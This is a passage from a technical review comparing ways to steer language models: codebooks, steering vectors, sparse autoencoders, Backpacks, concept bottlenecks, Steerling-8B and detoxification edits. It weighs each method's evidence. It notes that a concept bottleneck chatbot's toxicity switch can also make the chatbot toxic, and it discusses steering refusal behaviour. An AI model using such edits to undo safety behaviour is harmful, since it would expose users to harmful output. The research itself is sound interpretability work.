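The codes therefore carry very little information. Eight codes chosen from 10,000 carry at most 91 bits, while the 64 numbers that a head normally outputs in the larger language model could carry 1,024 bits at 16 bits each. The sum of the codes still goes into the hidden vector as usual, so the hidden vector remains continuous.

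The choice of codes is all-or-nothing, so it has no useful gradient. Tamkin and colleagues therefore train with a straight-through estimator, which computes gradients for the earlier layers as if the codebook passed the activation on unchanged. Of the codes, only the chosen ones receive gradients. The loss is the ordinary language-modelling loss plus a reconstruction loss, the mean squared error between the activation and the sum of its codes. Without the reconstruction loss, codes can keep growing longer, since their length doesn't affect which ones the model picks.

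Finetuning changes the whole network along with the codes. When Tamkin and colleagues trained only the codes, their larger language model predicted 31% of next tokens correctly, compared with 46% when they trained the rest of the network too. A codebook model is therefore a new model that predicts somewhat worse than the original, and its codes don't describe the original.

### A test with known states

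Natural text comes with no list of correct features, so Tamkin and colleagues first used a finite-state machine, a system that is always in one of a fixed set of states. Theirs had 100 states, numbered 00 to 99, and moved at random from each state to one of 10 others. A four-layer transformer received the states digit by digit, so 18, 00, 39 became 1, 8, 0, 0, 3, 9. Its attention heads and MLPs had codebooks, with only one code active in each codebook (k = 1).

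Many codes in the later MLPs represented a single state. When such a code was active, the machine was in the matching state 97.1% of the time on average. For each code, Tamkin and colleagues searched for the most precise neuron that detected the state equally often, and these neurons averaged 70.5%. Single neurons are a weak comparison because the dense layer may store its features in superposition. A state would then lie along a direction that combines many neurons, and a probe might have found it.

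They then replaced the active MLP codes with the codes for a different state and let the model continue. Over 500 random pairs of states, the model's predictions shifted almost entirely to those for the new state. Changing one MLP layer or all the attention layers had a much smaller effect. This is good evidence that the model uses the codes. But with k = 1, a code is the MLP's entire output, and an editor could make a similar swap in a dense transformer by copying whole MLP outputs from a run in the other state. The codebook makes the swap easier because the editor can look up the right vector in a list. The model in this test made valid moves only 64% of the time, compared with 97% without codebooks.

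### Switching on a topic

The larger language model has 410 million parameters and 24 layers, and was finetuned on Wikipedia articles. Each of its 384 attention heads has its own codebook, with eight codes active at a time, and the codebooks contain 3.84 million codes in total. To find the few that represent topics, Tamkin and colleagues looked for codes active on more than half the tokens of some passage, since a topic usually lasts longer than a word or phrase. They then read other texts in which each candidate was active and kept the codes that fitted a topic.

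Steering switches on a topic's codes at every token of the prompt and every generated token. In the partial version, each topic code replaces the active code least similar to the head's activation, so a head with two topic codes loses two of its eight normal codes. In the full version, eight copies of one topic code replace all the active codes in the head. The table gives the percentage of texts that mentioned the topic.

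| Topic | Heads changed | Codes replaced per head (partial) | Unsteered | Partial | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video game | 4 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 55.0 | 75.0 |
| Football | 8 | 2.3 | 7.5 | 47.5 | 95.0 |
| Movie | 5 | 2.4 | 27.5 | 42.5 | 90.0 |
| Song | 11 | 1.5 | 20.0 | 32.5 | 85.0 |

Changing eight of the 384 heads was enough to put football into nearly every text. Partial replacement gave similar results in a one-layer model of children's stories, where mentions of fire rose from 2.5% to 100% and mentions of dragons from 2.5% to 65%.

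All the percentages are multiples of 2.5, which suggests 40 texts per condition. The rises under full replacement are far too large to be due to chance. The partial result for songs is less certain because it would be a rise from 8 texts to 13.

Tamkin and colleagues counted a text as on topic if it matched any word in a short list for that topic. The football list includes "goal", "player" and "league". The video-game list contains only "game", so a report on a football game would count as being about video games. If parts of words also count as matches, "king" in the princess list would match "looking", which might explain why 40% of unsteered stories counted as mentioning a princess.

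They did not score fluency, but they describe the stories as often incoherent. In one sample, the model continued the prompt "The war was fought" by saying that the war "was only the second game to deal with one-on-one battles". They say the topic usually enters grammatically, sometimes many words into the text. We can't tell how much of the incoherence comes from steering, because small models often write incoherent stories without it.

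The experiment also did not include a steered dense transformer for comparison, so the table shows that the codes affect the topic but not whether they do so better than a steering vector would.

### Building a steering vector

A dense transformer has no list of codes, so an editor has to construct a vector for the topic. The simplest recipe is activation addition, which Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, based on a single pair of contrasting prompts. One pair was "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly". The editor runs the model on both prompts and records the hidden vectors h₊ and h₋ that enter a chosen layer. The difference becomes the steering vector, and a number c sets its strength:

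h ← h + c(h₊ − h₋)

Activation addition computes one difference for each token position and adds them at the start of the user's prompt. It needs no training.

In the GPT-2 XL test, which resembles the codebook test, Turner and colleagues counted completions that contained wedding-related words such as "bride" or "honeymoon". Over 90% of completions contained such words with the vector in the best layer, compared with about 2% without the vector. The two tests used different models, topics and word lists, but this result is no reason to think that codes steer more strongly than vectors.

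Turner and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 judge whether completions were about a range of other topics. Steering raised the share that were by only 5% to 20%, with no clear increase for "art". The smaller effect may be partly due to the scoring method, since a text can contain the word "bride" without being about weddings, but this test also used different vectors and settings.

One pair of prompts can differ in ways that have nothing to do with the topic. Contrastive activation addition, introduced by Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, reduces this problem by averaging over many pairs:

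v = average over all pairs of (h₊ − h₋)

For example, if two pairs give differences of (2, 1) and (2, −1), the average is (2, 0), so the part they share remains and the rest cancels. Each of their pairs is the same multiple-choice question with two different answer letters, and they take the difference at the letter. They then add the average vector at every position after the user's prompt. They target behaviours, such as refusing requests or agreeing with the user, rather than topics.

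Averaging removes only the differences that vary from pair to pair. If all the positive prompts are also longer or more formal, the vector will include length or formality. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) automatically constructs closely matched prompts for a pair of words. To move a model from "bank" to "treasury", for instance, it gives both sets of prompts clues that fit either word, such as "money", then adds "teller" to the "bank" prompts and "bonds" to the "treasury" prompts.

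### Choosing the layer and the strength

The editor must also choose where to add the vector and how strongly. Researchers usually try many layers and keep the one that works best. The wedding vector worked best at layer 6 of GPT-2 XL and less well in later layers. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, Panickssery and colleagues found the largest effects around layer 13 for every behaviour they tested.

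Steering too weakly changes nothing, and steering too strongly ruins the text. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives an example in which the target is hair and the prompt is "She saw". At low strength, the model writes about a woman in dark clothes. At the best strength, it describes a girl with messy hair, and at high strength it repeats the word "hair" over and over. A word-list score can't distinguish the last two texts, since both mention hair.

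Strong steering usually damages text before turning it into gibberish. Panickssery and colleagues limited their multipliers because larger ones lowered the quality of free-form answers, as judged by GPT-4 and human readers. In larger tests in *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), every increase in strength made the model worse at following instructions. In the earlier layers tested, too much strength even made the target concept less prominent.

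### A stricter test of dense steering

AxBench measures both whether steered text contains the intended concept and how good the text is. Wu and colleagues chose 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. For each concept, they had another model write training examples, which they used to fit most of the methods. The steered model then answered ordinary instructions, and a language model gave each answer separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for containing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. They used half of the instructions to choose the steering strength and the other half to measure the result.

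The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and an answer with a zero on any scale scores zero. An answer such as "Hair hair hair" would therefore score zero, however well it represents the concept.

The methods in the table include sparse autoencoders, the closest thing to a codebook for an existing dense transformer. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild each of the model's hidden vectors as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from a long list. The original model stays frozen. Unlike a code, which is either on or off, a feature can be active to any degree.

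| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.894 |
| LoRA finetuning | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one trained direction) | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.165 |

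The difference of averages is a steering vector much like those described above, but it compares texts with and without the concept instead of matched pairs. It averaged only 0.239. The lowest possible score above zero is 1, for ratings of 1, 1 and 1, so at least three-quarters of the answers got a zero on some scale. ReFT-r1 also adds a single direction, but it learns that direction by training the steered model to produce the example texts. Its much better score suggests that much of the problem is how editors find the direction.

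Success at detecting a concept was a poor guide to success at steering it. The difference of averages was among the best methods for recognizing which texts contained a concept. When Wu and colleagues chose autoencoder features by how well they detected the concept, detection improved greatly but steering became slightly worse. This matters for codebooks too, because Tamkin and colleagues chose their topic codes by looking at the texts that activated them. The chosen codes did change the topic, but we can't tell from the results how often a promising code fails.

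### Selecting better features

Arad and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders did badly on AxBench largely because of how features were chosen. They distinguish features that respond to certain words in the input from features that make the model produce certain words. Few features do both. In Gemma 2, the first kind were concentrated in the first half of the layers and the second kind in the last third.

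One way to test whether a feature affects the output is to turn it up sharply on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and check whether the words that the feature's direction favours become more likely. A feature that responded to the word "primary" failed this test. At medium strength it had no visible effect on the text, and at high strength the model repeated "school", as if continuing from "primary".

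Keeping only features that did well on this check gave AxBench scores of 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B. Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement on the original AxBench scores of 0.191 and 0.140. But their rerun without the check scored 0.293 and 0.387, so selection raised the score by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. Selection also drops the concepts whose features fail the check, while the scores for LoRA and ReFT-r1 include every concept. The result is still useful to an editor who can choose among many features, but it is weaker evidence of how well an arbitrary concept can be steered.

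Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) got better results in *Steering LLMs?* by changing the labels. The AxBench concepts came from automatic descriptions of autoencoder features, and many of those descriptions are shallow or wrong. Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched features to tags, such as "baseball", that people put on Stack Exchange posts. They kept the 50 best matches for each forum and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. For several forums, steering Gemma 2 9B with these features scored about as well as LoRA had on AxBench.

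Prompting still did better, and its scores also rose, possibly because the tags are simpler than the original descriptions. LoRA might also have improved with simpler concepts, but its reference score was measured on the original ones. Jørgensen and Hansen found that the check on a feature's output made only a modest difference in their experiments. They call feature steering a form of controlled damage to the model and consider it more useful for research than in products.

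The best way to choose features is still unsettled. An autoencoder sometimes splits one concept across several similar features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that also selecting those similar features can work better than taking only the ones with the highest statistical scores.

### Steering across models

A method that works on Gemma may fail on another model. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. It did not test topic steering or vectors from contrasting prompts, so its results are only indirect evidence here.

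Two of the methods turn worked examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital, into a vector. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the attention heads that contribute most to the task. A task vector is a hidden state copied from a prompt with five examples. A working vector should let the model do the task without examples. The table gives the percentage of model-task pairs that reached a given share of the accuracy the model had with five examples in its prompt.

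| Method | At least half | At least 90% | All of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47 | 20 | 12 |
| Function vector, tuned | 76 | 52 | 28 |
| Task vector, best layer | 69 | 35 | 16 |

The tuned results are optimistic because Da Silva and colleagues took the best result from a wide search over layers, strengths and numbers of heads. Even so, almost a quarter of the combinations failed to reach half the accuracy of ordinary examples. The best layer varied widely between models and tasks, and some models did not respond at any layer. The third method they tested, DoLa, compares the model's final predictions with those of an earlier layer to make answers more factual. It helped Llama 1 and Pythia but made little difference to most of the others.

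Contrasting prompts have also failed to produce steering vectors that work across models. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) used such prompts to shift three models' answers to a questionnaire about moral values. Changing the prompt moved scores by 20 to 33 points, but no steering vector built from a single pair of prompts worked in all three models. In two of them, the vectors completely disrupted the pattern of answers. The experiment only used layer 15 in each model, so some of the vectors might have worked at a different layer.

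Results also vary within a single model. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence that a steering vector with the right effect on average can have no effect on some inputs and the opposite effect on others. Steering vectors also often fail on prompts that differ from those used to build them.

One possible cause is that the vector has the same strength at every token. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) describes prompting as activation steering whose strength varies from token to token, and trains a steering method to imitate it. An instruction to write about weddings could then have a large effect where a new subject begins and hardly any in the middle of a name. A codebook model with a topic code switched on at every token has the same limitation, although Tamkin and colleagues saw topics appear late, where they suited the text.

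### Topic control in a Backpack

The Backpack paper includes a comparison with a dense transformer. Hewitt and colleagues describe each topic by one to three words, such as "arts" and "culture", and score every sense vector in the vocabulary by how strongly it favours those words. The model then multiplies the highest-scoring senses by a number above 1 whenever they occur in the text. At the middle setting, it multiplies the top 20% of senses by 2.2 and the next 20% by 1.5.

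As in the gender edits, the multiplier scales what a sense adds to each logit. It falls back towards 1 as the model generates words that the sense makes more likely, which presumably helps prevent repetition like that in the "hair" example.

For the dense transformer, Hewitt and colleagues used PPLM (Plug and Play Language Models), a 2019 method that repeatedly adjusts the model's activations along a gradient that makes the topic words more likely. PPLM is considerably slower than scaling senses. They generated 500 texts for each of 17 topics and used a classifier to judge whether each text was on topic. MAUVE measures how closely a collection of generated texts resembles human text, and higher scores are better.

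| Model | Control | On topic | Share of topic words | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | none | 6.8% | 0.0% | 0.95 |
| Transformer | PPLM, moderate | 23.9% | 2.6% | 0.81 |
| Transformer | PPLM, stronger | 37.7% | 12.3% | 0.41 |
| Transformer | PPLM, strongest | 40.8% | 18.8% | 0.25 |
| Backpack | none | 7.4% | 0.0% | 0.92 |
| Backpack | middle | 24.3% | 1.5% | 0.90 |
| Backpack | strongest | 35.3% | 3.5% | 0.83 |

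For a given amount of topic control, the Backpack kept its text clearly closer to human writing than the transformer, which was steered with PPLM. The transformer's text was slightly better before steering. With about 24% of texts on topic, its score on MAUVE, a measure of similarity to human text, had fallen by 0.14, while the Backpack's had fallen by 0.02. PPLM reached a higher share of texts on topic at its strongest setting, but almost a fifth of the words in those texts were the topic words themselves.

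The Backpack result is better evidence for an editable architecture than the codebook results, since it includes a dense baseline and a measure of quality. But the baseline is old, and Hewitt and colleagues did not compare the Backpack with a steering vector. Control was also modest, with about two-thirds of texts still off topic at the Backpack's strongest setting. The codebook model's 95% for football isn't comparable, because a text passed that test if it contained just one word from a list.

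### How much tuning codes avoid

A codebook is convenient mainly because someone who wants to steer towards football can search a finished list of codes. Each code is either on or off, so no one has to decide how active it must be for a text to count as an example. The Backpack is even easier to search, because a dot product with the topic words ranks its senses automatically. For a dense transformer, an editor has to write contrasting prompts or train a sparse autoencoder, although some models have published autoencoders.

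Codes also have a fixed length, which Tamkin and colleagues present as an advantage over trying many strengths of a vector at every layer. This reduces the search but doesn't eliminate it, because the number of codes replaced in each head acts as a coarse strength setting. Going from partial to full replacement doubled the mentions of football from 47.5% to 95%. In the partial tests, video games had the most replacements per head and gained the most, while songs had the fewest and gained the least. Full replacement also removes everything else the head would have contributed at that token, which could plausibly damage the text.

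No one has tested whether codes steer better than a vector at the same text quality, or whether topic codes work in models with more than 410 million parameters. The first question would take little work to answer, because Tamkin and colleagues also finetuned the original 410-million-parameter transformer on the same Wikipedia text without codebooks. A researcher could build a football vector for that model, tune its layer and strength, and compare it with the football codes on the same prompts, scoring topic and fluency separately.

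## Reducing toxic output

A drop in toxicity means little unless we also measure how the edit changed the rest of the model's output, because a model that writes gibberish or refuses every request also produces no toxic text.

The word "toxic" covers two behaviours. In some experiments, a model continues the start of a sentence, and a classifier scores the continuation for insults and profanity. In others, a user asks for something dangerous, such as instructions for making explosives, and the score is the share of requests that produce a harmful answer. Methods for editing dense transformers have cut insults to about a tenth of their original level, with a known loss of fluency. The main measured result for an architecture built to be edited is on dangerous requests, where harmful answers from a concept bottleneck model fell from 80% to 29%. Its developers gave no figures for fluency or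 for harmless requests.

### Neurons with names

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) adds a concept bottleneck to Llama 3 8B. The transformer processes the text as usual, and two new layers each take its final hidden vector as input. The concept layer has one neuron for each named concept, such as "sports news". It replaces negative activations with zero, because a negative value could mean either the absence of the concept or its opposite. The unsupervised layer has unnamed neurons, which supply the other information the model needs to choose a word, such as grammar.

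One last matrix turns the outputs of both layers into logits. Leaving out a constant for each word,

logit of w = Σ_c a_c W_cw + Σ_j u_j V_jw

Here a_c is the activation of concept neuron c, and W_cw is the weight that connects that neuron to the word w. Similarly, u_j is the activation of unnamed neuron j, and V_jw is the weight that connects it to w.

An editor steers the model by changing a concept neuron's activation from a_c to a new value a′, which changes the logit of w by exactly (a′ − a_c)W_cw. In an invented example, the "sports" neuron has a weight of 0.03 to "match" and −0.01 to "senate". Raising its activation from 2 to 100 adds 2.94 to the logit of "match" and subtracts 0.98 from that of "senate", which multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 50 in favor of "match". This calculation is as exact as the one for scaling a Backpack's sense, but a concept neuron acts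 at every position, while a sense acts only where its word occurs.

During training, the concept layer learns to give the highest activation to the concept that matches the text's label, while the whole model learns to predict the next word. A penalty keeps most of the weights between concept neurons and words at or near zero. The labels came from four existing datasets: film reviews (SST2) and Yelp reviews marked positive or negative, news articles of four types (AG News), and encyclopedia entries in 14 categories (DBpedia).

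### Leakage past the bottleneck

Nothing described so far forces the last matrix to use the concept neurons. The unsupervised layer receives the same hidden vector, so it can also encode that a text is about sport, and the model can use that layer to predict sports words. The "sports" neuron would still be active on sports articles and would look interpretable, but turning it up would have little effect.

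Sun and colleagues counter this with adversarial training. They train a small linear classifier to identify the concept from the unsupervised layer's output, and they train the unsupervised layer to make the classifier's predictions uniform. With four types of news, the classifier would ideally assign each a probability of 25%. They discard the classifier after training.

A linear classifier makes sense as the adversary because the matrix that produces the logits is also linear. If no linear classifier can do better than guessing, the unsupervised layer's average output is the same for every concept, and so is the average amount it adds to each logit. Information about the concept can still get through in individual texts, and the method depends on the classifier staying good enough during training to detect leaks.

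To test steering, Sun and colleagues set the target neuron to 100 and the other concept neurons to zero, then generated 100-token texts without a prompt. Steerability is the share of these texts that a separate classifier assigned to the target category. The table gives the perplexity of the generated text, measured with the ordinary Llama 3 8B.

| Dataset | Model | Concept accuracy | Steerability | Perplexity |
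|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (2 concepts) | bottleneck | 96.4% | 82% | 116.2 |
| | without adversarial training | 96.8% | 57% | 59.2 |
| | finetuned Llama 3 | 96.9% | not steered | 84.7 |
| Yelp (2) | bottleneck | 98.6% | 95% | 13.0 |
| | without adversarial training | 98.3% | 69% | 12.4 |
| | finetuned Llama 3 | 98.5% | not steered | 6.6 |
| AG News (4) | bottleneck | 94.4% | 85% | 18.3 |
| | without adversarial training | 94.2% | 52% | 17.9 |
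| | finetuned Llama 3 | 94.9% | not steered | 12.5 |
| DBpedia (14) | bottleneck | 99.2% | 76% | 37.6 |
| | without adversarial training | 99.3% | 21% | 35.1 |
| | finetuned Llama 3 | 99.2% | not steered | 41.5 |

Adversarial training greatly improved steering but barely changed how well the neurons recognized concepts. On DBpedia, the model trained without it identified 99.3% of concepts correctly, but setting a neuron produced the intended category only 21% of the time. That is still better than chance (about 7% with 14 categories), so some concept information was passing through the named neurons.

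Sun and colleagues consider the perplexities similar to those of the finetuned model, since incoherent text can have a perplexity of about 500. But perplexity on Yelp nearly doubled, from 6.6 to 13.0, and on SST2 adversarial training itself raised it from 59.2 to 116.2.

The finetuned Llama 3 has no steerability score because nobody tried to steer it, though doing so with a prompt or a steering vector would have been an obvious comparison. The experiment therefore shows that concept neurons can control the category of a text, but not that they do so better than a method for dense transformers.

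### A chatbot with a toxicity switch

In the same paper, Sun and colleagues applied the design to toxicity. They finetuned Llama 3 8B into a chatbot with four concept neurons, using two sets of conversations, ToxicDPOqa and toxic-chat. Two neurons detect whether the user's request is benign or harmful, and the other two control whether the reply is benign or toxic. The detectors classified 99.96% of test requests correctly, and replies matched the chosen setting 91.4% of the time.

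These figures come without a baseline or a measure of fluency. If most of the harmful requests came from one of the two datasets, the detectors could also have scored well by recognizing that dataset's style. The switch works in both directions, so anyone with access to the neurons can also make the chatbot toxic.

The paper's most informative test of removing a concept uses a related model that classifies Yelp reviews instead of writing text. Switching off its "overpriced" neuron changed 2,726 predictions from negative to positive. A separate language model judged that 2,162 of those reviews, or 79%, clearly complained about the price. The other 21% may be side effects of the neuron having learned something besides "overpriced", or the language model may have missed some complaints.

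### Steerling-8B

Sun and colleagues used at most 14 concepts at a time in their text-generating models. Steerling-8B, the model that Madsen and colleagues describe, has more than 33,000 known concepts, each with a name and a description. An automatic annotator labelled the training text with these concepts. The model also has about three times as many discovered concepts, which it learns without labels and which have no names.

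Each concept has a direction, which is a learned vector, and an activation between 0 and 1 for every token. The model multiplies each direction by its activation and adds the results, giving a vector k for the known concepts and a vector u for the discovered ones. Whatever remains of the transformer's final hidden vector h is the residual:

r = h − k − u

The sum k + u + r then goes to the output matrix. With W_y as the row of that matrix for the word y,

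logit of y = k · W_y + u · W_y + r · W_y

In the latest version, at most 32 known and 128 discovered concepts are active for each token, so an editor can list everything that contributed to that token except the residual.

The labels apply to passages, not individual words, so the model combines its activations for a concept into the probability that at least one token expresses it, which is one minus the product of (1 − activation) over the passage. For example, two tokens with activations of 0.5 each give 0.75. Further losses train the discovered concepts to reconstruct what the known ones leave out and to be statistically independent of them. Training also randomly drops the residual, at a rate of 10% at first and 30% later, to keep the model from relying on it too heavily.

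Leakage can also go the other way, when a named concept carries information that its name doesn't cover. The word-prediction loss encourages this because extra information in an activation may help the model guess the next word. For much of training, Madsen and colleagues therefore often replaced the predicted activations with the labels, which can't contain anything extra.

### Injection and suppression while the text forms

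Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model that fills in a block of 64 masked positions over several steps, in any order, before moving on to the next block. To inject a concept, an editor adds the concept's direction to the hidden vector at every position that is still masked, in every layer from a chosen one upwards. *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) notes that this effect weakens as the block fills up, which helps to preserve the quality of the text.

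The same strength can affect one concept far more than another, so Madsen and colleagues set each concept's strength by dividing a fixed target by the most that one unit of its direction can add to any word's logit. With a target of 10, a direction that adds at most 0.5 gets a strength of 20, and one that adds at most 2 gets a strength of 5.

Suppression has two versions. In the one Nguyen describes, the editor deletes the concept's contribution in the bottleneck, which subtracts the concept's activation times (its direction · W_y) from the logit of each word y. The residual must keep its old value, because recalculating it as h − k − u would add the deleted contribution back.

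The version in Madsen and colleagues is more aggressive. It pushes the hidden vectors in the opposite direction to the concept, and also lowers the logits of the words that the concept favours:

new logit of v = old logit of v − s × max(0, e · W_v)

Here e is the concept's direction scaled to length one, and s is the strength. Without the max, the subtraction would raise the score of every word that the concept lowers. When Madsen and colleagues left out the max for a concept for academic and commercial publishing, unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely.

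Because this formula doesn't contain the concept's activation, it penalizes the same words by the same amount in every context, even when the concept is absent. This half of suppression therefore resembles a soft ban on a list of words. An editor could apply the same penalty to a dense transformer using any direction found for the concept.

### Which suppression results are measurements?

Most of the published examples of suppression in Steerling-8B are demonstrations. Nguyen removes the concept "Tenant-landlord Legal Relations" while the model answers a question about a landlord who won't return a deposit. The example from publishing shows the logits of about a dozen words. We can't tell from either example how often suppression works.

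There is better evidence for injecting concepts. Nguyen tested 100 concepts with 20 prompts each and had a language model rate the 2,000 texts. The average score for expressing the concept rose from 0.015 to 0.783, while the quality score fell from 1.633 to 1.371.

The only measurement that includes suppression comes from a company post, Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026). It reports a test on prompts from WildGuard, a collection that includes requests about weapons, chemical agents, self-harm and manipulation. The unedited model gave harmful responses to 80% of the prompts. With concept control, the rate fell to 29%, lower than the rate for a Llama 8B model finetuned on 10,000 corrective examples.

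Concept control here combines suppression with response steering. The editor records which concepts are active in the sentence "I cannot help with that" and imposes the same pattern on the model's reply to another prompt. We can't tell how much of the drop came from suppressing harmful concepts and how much from copying a refusal. The post attributes the 29% figure to the combination, but a caption attributes it to "both concept steering approaches", which could mean that each reached it alone.

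A model that refused everything would score 0% on this test, so the missing information about harmless prompts matters a great deal. The comparison with finetuning is also weak, because it uses a different base model and doesn't include that model's score before finetuning. Guide Labs calls the evaluation initial and says it has only begun to test how reliable the approach is.

### Do the concepts drive the output?

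Training a neuron to match a label makes it a good detector, but a detector can be accurate without affecting the model's output. Madsen and colleagues raise this objection to probes on dense transformers, and it also applies to concept bottlenecks. The DBpedia result above confirms it for one model, which had 99.3% accuracy but 21% steerability.

In Steerling-8B, every logit is exactly the sum of a known, a discovered and a residual part. This would be true for any set of concepts, because the residual is defined as whatever the other two parts leave out. If someone replaced all the concept directions with random vectors, the residual would absorb the difference. An editor can use the linear path to calculate the effect of deleting a concept's contribution, but the path doesn't guarantee that this contribution is large or that it matches the concept's name.

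Madsen and colleagues use a score called concept contribution to measure how much of a logit comes from the concepts. The score is the sum of the absolute sizes of the logit's known and discovered parts, divided by the total including the residual. Steerling-8B scores 0.876, so the residual accounts for only about an eighth. But the score combines the known concepts, which are named, with the discovered ones, which are not. If the known part of a logit were 0.5, the discovered part 8 and the residual 1.2, the score would also be 0.876, although the named concepts would account for only about 5% of the total.

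Leaving out the residual raises the score to 1 by construction, but doing so in a smaller trial model reduced capability too much, so Madsen and colleagues kept it. Some of what the model needs therefore doesn't fit into either set of concepts.

The strongest evidence for the objection is a failure that Madsen and colleagues report themselves. After the main training run, the model had a concept contribution of 0.851 but could not be steered reliably. When they injected less frequent concepts, roughly a third never became active in the bottleneck at any strength. Prompting gave a better balance of concept and quality than injection, with a combined score of 1.156 against 1.020. They concluded that the model had not been trained with injected concepts and had no way to respond to them.

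To remedy this, Madsen and colleagues added four short phases of training in which they injected concepts and rewarded the model for activating them and for using words associated with them. After this and other changes to the training, the combined score rose to 1.148, roughly what prompting had achieved before. In a separate trial that isolated their effect, the four phases raised the score from 1.088 to 1.189 with little change on general benchmarks.

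The named directions do seem to point towards suitable words. A language model rated how well each direction's most favoured words match the concept's name, and the average was 3.73 out of 5 even before the practice phases, when no loss had yet trained for this directly. The concepts therefore needn't be empty for the objection to hold. Control can be poor even when detection is accurate, the sum is exact and the concept contribution is high, so the only convincing test is to change a concept and measure the effect on the text.

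Injection is activation steering with a direction that the model learned in training. The editor adds the direction in the transformer's layers, below the bottleneck. Because the result then passes through non-linear computation as well as the linear path, its effect on a logit can't be calculated in advance.

### Detoxifying dense transformers

Methods for editing dense transformers have been tested for longer on insults and profanity. LM-Steer (2024) learns a linear change to the model's output word embeddings from examples of toxic and non-toxic comments. It is now used mainly as a baseline. *Breaking Bad Tokens* (Goyal, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) compares it and several other methods with steering by sparse autoencoder features in GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B.

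The researchers fed each model a passage of profane and derogatory words and noted which features were active on the most tokens. They discarded features with irrelevant descriptions, which left three to eight per layer. They then either set a toxic feature to zero or subtracted its direction from the hidden vector. At a strength of 1, the direction is multiplied by the largest activation in the autoencoder's training data before it is subtracted.

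The models continued 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, and a classifier called Detoxify scored 20 tokens of each continuation from 0 to 1. Setting features to zero lowered average toxicity by about 0.14 in GPT-2 and by 0.05 to 0.08 in Gemma. DPO, which trains a model to prefer the better of two texts, lowered it more in both models, as did LM-Steer in Gemma. Subtracting a feature's direction can have a larger effect than zeroing the feature, which only removes what the feature was adding. At high strengths, subtraction gave lower toxicity than every baseline.

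In GPT-2, subtracting one feature in layer 5 brought toxicity close to zero at strengths of 2 and above, but almost all the continuations were already incoherent from 1.5 upwards. Scores on seven standard benchmarks changed little. Even at the highest strength, the largest drop was about 6%, on BoolQ. Most of these benchmarks involve choosing between given answers, which a model can apparently still do when it can no longer write coherent text.

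Steering reduced Gemma's fluency much less than GPT-2's. At the highest strength, toxicity fell to 0.11, while the share of fluent texts was about the same as without steering. Goyal and colleagues can't say whether the difference is due to Gemma's larger size or its different type of autoencoder. They also tested subtracting a feature's direction only if the feature is active somewhere in the text, or only at the tokens where it is active. In GPT-2, these methods preserved fluency far better than constant steering but removed less toxicity. In Gemma, they removed almost as much toxicity as constant steering.

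Toxicity after steering was an average of 0.062 higher with 65,000 features than with 16,000, because the larger autoencoder had split toxicity into several narrower features. Subtracting all of them together removed most of this difference. Steerling-8B could have a similar problem, since a harmful subject may be spread over several of its 33,000 known concepts and an unknown number of discovered ones.

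The most recent results, from October 2026, are for Qwen2.5-7B. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* uses an autoencoder of a different sort, which compresses the final hidden vector into a code with as little information about toxicity as possible. A decoder then rebuilds the vector from the code and a label, either "toxic" or "non-toxic". Simply replacing each hidden vector with its non-toxic reconstruction ruined the text, raising perplexity from 3.44 to 2,807, because the reconstruction was too inaccurate. Steering therefore adds only the difference between the two reconstructions:

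h′ = h + β × (non-toxic reconstruction − toxic reconstruction)

Errors shared by both reconstructions cancel out, and β sets the strength of the edit. The edit applies to every generated token, so the model doesn't have to detect toxicity first.

### Comparing methods at equal fluency

Goyal and colleagues varied the strength of their own method but ran LM-Steer and DPO with default settings. A method with adjustable strength can always reach lower toxicity if nobody limits the damage to the text. The Qwen experiment avoids this unequal comparison by varying the strength of every method. It uses 1,000 prompts and measures toxicity with Detoxify over 20 tokens, perplexity under the unedited model, and topicality, which is the similarity in meaning between a prompt and its continuation.

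Mean matching shifts the average toxic hidden vector to the non-toxic average, and MiMiC also matches how the vectors vary. The table's last column gives the nonlinear method's estimated toxicity at each row's perplexity, linearly interpolated between its own results.

| Method (strength) | Toxicity | Perplexity | Topicality | Nonlinear method at that perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.163 | 3.44 | 0.387 | |
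| Mean matching (1.5) | 0.095 | 3.74 | 0.358 | 0.091 |
| Activation addition (1) | 0.076 | 4.03 | 0.335 | 0.066 |
| Activation addition (1.5) | 0.047 | 4.98 | 0.301 | 0.035 |
| Activation addition (2) | 0.029 | 6.60 | 0.264 | 0.020 |
| MiMiC (0.5) | 0.078 | 3.94 | 0.351 | 0.069 |
| MiMiC (0.9) | 0.034 | 5.28 | 0.302 | 0.032 |
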